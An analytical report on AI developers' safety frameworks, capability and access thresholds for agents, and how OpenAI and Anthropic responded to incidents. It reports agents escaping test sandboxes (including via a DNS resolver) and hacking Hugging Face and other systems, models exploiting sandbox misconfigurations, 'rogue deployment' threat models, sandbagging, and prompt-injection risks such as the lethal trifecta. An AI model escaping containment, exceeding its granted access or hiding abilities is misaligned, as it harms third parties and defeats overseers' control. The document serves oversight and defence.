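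OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels: High, for models that make a known kind of severe harm more likely, and Critical, for models that could cause an unprecedented kind. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

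Aviation software levels work in a similar way, but they depend on what a failure could do to the aircraft, which engineers can work out from the design. Developers have to measure what a model can do to know whether it has reached a capability threshold. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but even a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Seven of the twelve policies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

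### Three policies compared

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus thresholds such as AI-accelerated progress | Signs that a model is High or Critical in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Signs that a model has reached a set level in weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research or misalignment |
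| Whether internal use counts | Yes; the August 2026 report covered a model that only staff could use | Fully at Critical; at High, OpenAI requires only security controls during development | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels |
| Who decides | Anthropic, though a separate trust can request an outside review | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | A governance body inside the company |

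Anthropic used to rely more on capability thresholds. It introduced regular Risk Reports in early 2026, after finding it increasingly hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. A report due every few months doesn't depend on a test detecting the crossing in time. But a report doesn't add a safeguard by itself, so someone still has to decide how to respond to its findings.

All three developers make the final decision themselves, but Anthropic gives outsiders the most formal role. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

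### OpenAI's first Critical models

OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

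OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and it added monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one would succeed. OpenAI therefore still needs its filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts.

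It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the threshold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in that serious attack during a test, was rated only High, which is below the level at which OpenAI requires full safeguards during development. OpenAI had set that level too high for the harm its testing could already cause.

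Outside evidence for the Critical rating arrived on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The UK institute, AISI, switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and had them try to take over the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

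| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The formula for a clean safety record also works for a perfect score. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, its chance of succeeding in all 12 runs is p^12, which is 5% when p is about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is therefore probably at least 78%. Twelve successful runs are enough to establish a dangerous ability, but 12 runs without an accident would establish very little about safety, because the model could still have an accident in more than one run in five.

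AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of the definition well because the models attacked a hardened target from start to finish and worked out their own way in. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models might therefore succeed less often against a real company, especially one with an alert security team, but that is a weak reason for OpenAI to have waited before adding safeguards.

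### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, a developer may produce dangerous capabilities faster than it can assess them.

In its August Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that Anthropic showed METR gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording is true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure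 was so close to two.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

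With a range that wide, nobody can reliably tell a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.1. The measurement is less precise than the threshold, so the result depends partly on who interprets it. A developer that would have to do more if its model crossed the threshold has a reason to read an ambiguous result as falling below it.

METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

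On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis, and acting on an expectation is sensible. If progress has doubled in speed, as much happens in the six months between two Risk Reports as used to happen in a year. A developer that waits until it has observed a dangerous acceleration may already be using the models responsible for it.

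However, this wording leaves open whether the July models had crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it. Outsiders can't tell, because to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why a threshold can fail to give warning

Tests now become too easy within months. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated the attack would take a human 20 hours. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a new network, Zero Energy, which models solved the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive said it had expected the new network to last much longer.

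A test that two models always pass can't show which is more dangerous. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra differ only in time and cost on the Zero Energy test. Other tests can still distinguish between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

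Developers may then turn to weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was right but inadequately supported, which makes it harder to know when it no longer holds.

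Thresholds also give late warning when developers apply them mainly at release. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A review before release could not have prevented this risk, because the agents were already running. Two months after the report, OpenAI's agents spent days on other people's servers before the company knew.

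Outsiders who test only released models can also miss a trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but he thinks this explanation is untenable once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

A model can also cross a capability level between two tests, since it keeps improving throughout training. Developers can allow for this by setting a warning level below the one that concerns them, just as a refinery's pressure alarm sounds before a vessel reaches its limit. The gap between the two levels has to cover the progress a model might make before the next test. OpenAI did something similar when it began acting in August on a rating it could not yet confirm.

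Finally, developers assess their own models. Anthropic's August report also argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed that argument separately in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

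If a model is safe mainly because it lacks some ability, its safety assessment no longer holds for a later model that has it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. METR got much more data for the November assessment but could publish less of what it had seen.

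### Whether the policies promise too much

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that these problems are more fundamental than a few poor tests. They say developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat everything else as acceptable. They compare this to crossing a minefield with a plan only for the mines one can detect.

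They want a policy to estimate the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it has no adequate safeguard, and the remaining risk. If a developer anticipates 90% of dangerous capabilities, detects 90% of those in time, and has a working safeguard for 90% of the ones it detects, about 27% of dangerous capabilities would still get through (1 − 0.9³).

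The detection figure may also fall as models improve, because a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The MIRI researchers argue that developers may have only a short period, or none at all, in which to detect some abilities before models learn to hide them.

The researchers examined policies from 2023 to 2025, so some of their criticism is out of date. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and has had outsiders review them. But it still describes risks with words such as "low", and the researchers want numbers others can check.

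The developers' best argument for not giving numerical risk estimates is that nobody knows how to produce them honestly. The Therac-25's safety analysts produced a very precise number that was worthless. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its policy by saying that understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". A qualitative threshold can also lead a company to act before anyone can calculate the risk. OpenAI began preparing for a Critical model while its evidence was incomplete, and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold because of models it had not yet built. Requiring a well-founded probability first might have delayed both decisions.

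This is a good argument for having thresholds, but a weak one for believing that a model below them is safe. Collman and colleagues would accept a rough guess as long as the developer stated its uncertainty and kept updating it. The July intrusion supports their broader point and shows that a policy can name the right capability but fail to account for how it will cause harm. OpenAI had anticipated dangerous hacking ability and was testing for it, but had not expected the agents to attack another company during the test.

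### What the law requires

Developers can follow a Code of Practice to meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those who sign it must define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to decide what to do about the next level before a model gets there. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so once Astra reached it, there was no further threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its rules in August.

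The Code also calls for lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life. Signatories must update their report to the European Commission's AI Office when they have reason to think their grounds for calling a risk acceptable no longer hold. A company that followed this rule faithfully would avoid much of the drift that let AISI keep its open internet connection.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a policy with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. Developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use, and send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Both sets of rules give developers considerable freedom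 to choose their thresholds, so a developer can set a threshold that is too high and still comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

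The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think such testing falls outside the AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, so that developers can study a dangerous model without first meeting every duty that comes with selling it. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could answer that it had designed the test to stay in a sandbox.

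OpenAI's position is stronger for the research model, which it never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling.

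## Reassessing when an agent is given more access

A company needs its own rule for when to reassess an agent, because giving an unchanged model too much power doesn't trigger a capability threshold. Suppose the company connects the office assistant to the payroll system. The model has gained no abilities, so its developer has no reason to test it again and probably never hears about the connection.

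The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, compares two agents that read the same hidden instruction. The attack does little when the agent works in a tight sandbox with few tools, but it can leak data or change systems when the agent can reach the computer's files and stored passwords. According to the brief, a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what it can change, and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. A developer can't learn what an agent's tools allow by testing the model alone.

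Companies still need capability thresholds, because a capable model may get access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not supposed to have an internet connection.

### What counts as more access

An access threshold is a preset level of permission, reach or unattended operation at which someone must make a new assessment. The table lists a suggested threshold for each of seven kinds of change. The numbers are illustrative, and different businesses would choose different ones.

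| What changes | Reassess when the agent can | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Use a password that can change a live system | A password may open more than its owner remembers |
| Private data | Read records about anyone except the person it is serving | One mistake can expose thousands of people |
| Outside networks | Contact an address that is not on an approved list | Data can leave, and strangers' instructions can come in |
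| Money | Spend more than $1,000 before a person checks the total | Many small payments can add up to a large one |
| Irreversible actions | Delete or send something the company can't restore or recall | Finding the mistake later doesn't repair it |
| Running time without a check | Work for more than an hour, or carry its memory into the next task | Errors compound, and a false note in memory can mislead it for weeks |
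| Number of agents | Run alongside more than ten others, or exchange messages with them | Rare failures become common, and agents can combine what they find |

An increase in the number of agents is easy to overlook, because each agent may have the same permissions as before. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm on any given day. A company with one agent should expect this to happen about once in 27 years. If the company runs 1,000 agents that fail independently, the chance that at least one does serious harm on a given day is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1000).

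Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal from Meta to forbid any agent from having all three at once, at least until defences against prompt injection improve. A company that doesn't want to forbid the combination can make it an access threshold, so that whoever approves the third permission has to look at the other two.

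### How other industries review changes

Since the 1990s, the US federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) has required chemical plants to review changes. It applies only above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable liquid. Paragraph (l) requires a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the plant must address the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. The plant must also train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

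The rule lets each employer decide who approves a change. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, suggests in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that the approval process should match the change. One authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor change whose effects everyone understands. A significant design change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

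A plant can skip this procedure for a "replacement in kind", which means a part that satisfies the original design specification, such as a new valve in place of a worn one. Replacing an agent's password with one that has identical permissions would qualify, but replacing its model would not, because nobody has a specification detailed enough to show that the two models behave alike.

Staff changes can also call for reassessment. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the American law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when a plant must review personnel changes. A company that applied the same idea to its AI office assistant would have reviewed the clerk's departure in June, even though the software had not changed.

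Medical device makers may want to retrain an AI model many times after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. They can ask the agency to approve a set of changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer needs to set the pass marks for the tests beforehand.

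Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs, and its maker wants to retrain it on pictures from newer cameras. The FDA authorises the device along with a plan for retraining it, which might require each new version to find at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. The maker can then release any version that follows the plan and passes the test, and only has to document the change internally. A version that finds 93% falls outside the plan, and the maker would probably need a new authorisation to release it. If the maker releases it without one, the FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop its sale.

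The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this means a change the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. CERRE's examples include adding functions that let a system use outside tools and act more autonomously. Guidance on EU product law suggests that the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

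The provider must sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements and keep that declaration for ten years, under the European Commission's *Article 47*. No outside body checks the assessment for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, under the European Commission's *Article 43*. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and then has to do the assessment and sign the declaration.

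This is the closest legal parallel to an access threshold, but it has large gaps. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The duty also depends on a system's purpose. The Act's list covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, so an agent that pays refunds probably falls outside it, regardless of how much money the agent can move.

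Assessing a modification requires an earlier assessment to compare it with, which general-purpose systems usually lack. CERRE also points out that an agent could take part in a high-risk activity without anyone having chosen to deploy it for that. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend the high-risk category to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

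Providers also have some control over what counts as a modification. If a provider's first assessment covers a wide range of future changes, fewer changes will be unforeseen. That is useful if the provider has tested those changes, but a broad description is no evidence that they are safe.

### A support assistant in five steps

Suppose a company has 50,000 customers who each pay $50 a month. It starts with a support assistant that answers questions using public web pages, then extends the assistant's powers in four steps. The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that each leaked customer record costs the company $20, and each loss listed is the amount that step adds.

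| What the assistant does | Worst credible loss | Can the company undo it? | Evidence required first | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from public pages | $5,000, from honouring a wrong price | Mostly | 300 test answers without a serious error | Support manager |
| Reads accounts | $1 million if it leaks every record; $20 per conversation if it can open only the current customer's | No | Attack tests showing that the database refuses requests for other accounts | Head of security |
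| Drafts refunds for a clerk | $2,000, if the clerk passes ten bad drafts | Partly | The clerk catches 19 of 20 wrong drafts planted as a test | Finance manager |
| Issues refunds up to $200 | $10 million if it pays every customer; $10,000 if it pays from a limited account | Partly | 3,000 drafts without an error, and a test that payments stop when the account is empty | Finance director |
| Administers the billing database | $3.5 million, from a month's lost bills and a leak of every record | Only from a separate backup | A rehearsed recovery, and trials on a copy of the database | Chief executive, with finance and security |

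Letting the assistant read accounts can do far more damage than letting it draft refunds, although it sounds more harmless. Account access also completes the lethal trifecta by adding private data to an assistant that already reads messages from strangers and writes back to them. Restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's account removes most of the danger. The database has to enforce that restriction, because a cleverly written message might cause the model to ignore an instruction.

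The drafting stage produces evidence for the next one. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 drafts without an error mean the true error rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. If the company issues 10,000 refunds a year, it should allow for up to ten wrong ones, which would cost at most $2,000. But the clerk has to record every draft she corrects, or the error count will be too low.

Those drafts also came from a period when a person reviewed them before any money was paid. Once people discover that the assistant pays without asking anyone, more of them will try to trick it, and the old error rate may no longer apply. The assistant therefore pays from an account that holds $10,000 and that only the finance department can refill, so losses between refills can't exceed that amount, whatever the error rate.

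The last step bypasses the earlier restriction to one customer's account, because an administrator can usually read every record. A leak of all 50,000 records becomes possible again. The chief executive should probably refuse. If the company mainly wants the assistant to correct addresses and cancel duplicate bills, a programmer can build a separate tool for each job, with no power to delete anything. Replit's customer lost his database to an agent that had much broader access than his project required.

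The company can also use the FDA's method. The finance director might agree in advance to raise the refund limit from $200 to $300 once the assistant has issued 3,000 refunds without an error, as long as the account never holds more than $10,000. The limit can then rise without another meeting. If the assistant makes an error after 2,000 refunds, the limit stays at $200 until someone has investigated.

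### Current practice

Under conditions Anthropic published in August 2026, certain outside testers need a further assessment before they give a model internet access. The conditions cover organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the tester must confirm this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first assess whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

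Before the real test, testers should also have the model try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should check that the task has a solution. The instructions must name the permitted targets and include the sentence "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. A monitor that has been given the limits must watch each run and, if it detects a violation, alert a person and end the test.

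These conditions address what went wrong in the spring and summer, but they exempt customers who use a model with its normal safeguards. A retailer could give such a model full control of its billing database without meeting any of the conditions. The exemption makes sense for a policy about hacking tests, but the retailer then has to set its own access thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, which addresses deployers more directly, recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because defences against prompt injection are still immature, it also recommends firm limits that a message to the model can't override. One design it describes, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in a stranger's email can't be treated as a command.

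The brief lists safeguards well but gives weaker guidance on when to reassess them. It says existing safeguards will need continuous reassessment as agents become more capable and more common, but does not specify which new permissions should prompt a reassessment. It considers the general security frameworks of NIST, the US standards agency, still relevant to the computers that agents run on, but says NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for the abilities of current agents. NIST has asked for information on how to secure agents, and Anthropic sent a response in March 2026.

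### When access changes during a task

An approval may be out of date within hours. Suppose the support assistant opens a customer's account and finds an administrator's password that a technician once pasted into the notes. If the assistant uses the password, it has crossed an access threshold even though nobody has given it a new permission.

In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, draws on the Hugging Face intrusion to argue that a long-running task can acquire new capabilities as it proceeds. He says each change should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. The agents in the intrusion had gained such a capability on 10 July, when one of them found other people's credentials in a public dataset.

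Alabi also blamed OpenAI for relying on an initial assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. He said this within days of the first disclosure, and OpenAI later put more emphasis on the shared package store and the warnings that staff did not act on. His recommendation is better supported than his diagnosis, because a review during the run could have helped under either explanation.

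People can't review every step of a long task, but software can pause it when specified events occur. For the support assistant, the software might pause the task when the assistant uses a password the company didn't issue to it, contacts a new address, starts another agent, or runs past its time limit. The software should cut off the new access during the pause, and someone with authority to end the task should decide whether it continues. That person also needs to know about earlier pauses so that they don't dismiss a series of odd events as minor by judging each one separately.

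### Whether such reviews would work

Permissions often grow in steps too small to prompt a review. A manager might raise an agent's refund limit from $200 to $250, then to $320 and then to $410. Each increase is under 30%, but together they more than double the limit. The best way to catch this is to compare each proposed limit with the one in place at the last full assessment. If the company reassesses whenever a proposed limit is at least double that earlier one, the third increase requires a review.

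Similarly, when a manufacturer argues that a new device is equivalent to one that has changed under an approved plan, the FDA requires it to compare the new device with the version from before those changes. NASA's engineers did the opposite with the O-rings, comparing new damage with whatever the last review had accepted. CERRE suggests that regulators could also periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work.

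Expiry dates on access also help. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. An agent's permissions can expire automatically, which makes them easier to remove than a physical change such as a temporary pipe. The Frontier Model Forum considers granting each permission only for the task that needs it, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

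A more serious objection is that reviews turn into paperwork, and a company can fill in every form without asking whether the agent has become too dangerous. Chemical plants had been subject to the rule on managing changes for more than a decade when the Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. Boeing's certification documents for the 737 MAX did not describe the expansion of MCAS to lower speeds.

No procedure fully prevents this, but a review is harder to fake if it includes a test that the agent can fail. A team can simply say yes when asked whether it has considered data protection, but it can't easily dispute the result when a reviewer tries to open another customer's account through the agent. OSHA also advises auditors to watch people work and interview them, as well as read the documents. An auditor of the support assistant could compare its current permissions with the ones someone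 approved.

Reviews also need to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. A company that demands a full assessment for every new web page the assistant may read will soon get careless assessments. It can use a checklist for small changes and save the full assessment for the database.

People who approve an agent's actions may do so by habit. A clerk who checks 960 refunds in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each one, and after a month of correct drafts she may stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval steps that users click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Such a step is worse than none if the company has removed other safeguards because it trusts the clerk.

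The company can reduce her workload, since asking her to concentrate harder won't help much. It can let small refunds through automatically, within the limited account, and send her only the 40 a day that are unusually large or hard to reverse, which would give her 12 minutes for each. It can also plant a few wrong drafts every month and count how many she catches. If she misses half of them, the company should stop counting her as a safeguard until it has fixed the cause, which may still be her workload.

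Strict limits can also lead staff to use unofficial tools. If the approved assistant can't read a spreadsheet, an employee may paste the data into a personal AI account or let an unapproved agent use her browser. The company then has less control than if it had let the approved assistant read the spreadsheet. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that narrower permissions can make agents less useful and asks deployers to weigh the restrictions against the lost usefulness.

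The best response to employees using unofficial agents is to make official approval faster. Some developers already offer directories of vetted tools, and companies can test other tools in a sandbox before connecting them to real data. A department that can get a low-risk tool approved the same day has little reason to hide one. For high-risk access, the company should enforce the limit in the system being accessed, so that it also applies to unofficial agents. If the billing database accepts changes only through approved tools, an employee's private agent can't delete it. But this doesn't protect data that employees are allowed to copy, such as a customer list that someone pastes into another company's chatbot.

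## When to repair, restrict or stop after a warning

The company's support assistant shows a customer someone else's address. The company had approved account access because the database was supposed to refuse requests for other customers' data, so part of the case for that approval is now false. The company can look for the fault while the assistant keeps working, remove account access and let it keep answering questions from public pages, or switch it off until someone has shown again that it is safe.

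Suppose a week without the assistant would cost $8,000 in temporary staff, and a leak of every customer record would cost $1 million. Stopping the assistant is worth it if the chance of a full leak that week is above 0.8%, but after one surprise the company can't tell whether it is. Removing the assistant's account access would prevent the same leak and might cost only $5,000, because staff would take over just the account questions. The company should therefore restrict the assistant, provided the company is right that the leak depends on that access.

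| Response | What the company has to know first | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair while running | The cause, and that any further failure before the repair will be small and reversible | Harm during the repair, and afterwards if the company fixed the wrong thing |
| Reduce access | Which access the failure depends on, and that the agent can't regain it by another route | Some of the agent's usefulness |
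| Stop until shown safe | That a serious failure is credible and nobody can yet put a limit on it | All of the agent's work, and growing pressure to restart |

Of the three responses, stopping requires the least evidence to begin, but resuming afterward requires the most. Repair is the reverse, which is partly why it is so tempting. OpenAI chose repair when it rebuilt its package store in early July. Its engineers knew which vulnerability the agents had used, but not that the agents would find another within about two days.

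Many security specialists still favour repair and restriction. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that some experts think familiar cybersecurity measures and policy choices can largely control the risk from AI agents. They may be right about the measures, but a company that relies on this argument has to check that those measures are in place.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

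After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI shut down the research model involved and blocked the test. In August it disclosed a broader pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" while it strengthened its safeguards. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI didn't stop all development, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies.

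The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the intrusion had made them more urgent. It had also concluded that its unreleased model Astra posed a Critical hacking risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level. So the pause had two causes, an accident and a rule written beforehand. Outsiders can predict, at least roughly, when a rule will lead to a pause, but whether an accident does depends on how alarmed the company's leaders are.

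OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again on 26 September. In *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by Fortune and Axios, Parekh (2026) traces the pause to an episode six days earlier, when an agent got out of its sandbox through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI said training would stay paused until it had added safeguards and improved alignment, and that this pause would not be its last. The August announcement gave a length of time, while this one makes the restart depend on a condition, but outsiders can't tell from "additional safeguards" how much would be enough.

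After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic says that before restarting the internal tests, it built a program that monitors for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the restart, Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and used automated monitors to search recent transcripts. The search found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

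For training, Anthropic adapted the program so that models would not learn to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed off until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the program was ready. This is a good way to restart because someone deals with each environment's particular risk before it is turned back on.

However, Anthropic restarted training after repairing only the containment, while it was still investigating its models' behaviour. That is defensible if the containment holds, and Anthropic had at least stopped relying on a single layer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as it followed its own safety rules.

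Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls and should use the extra time to build them.

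### OpenAI's escalation rules

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. The company's August plan would make that decision harder to repeat. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

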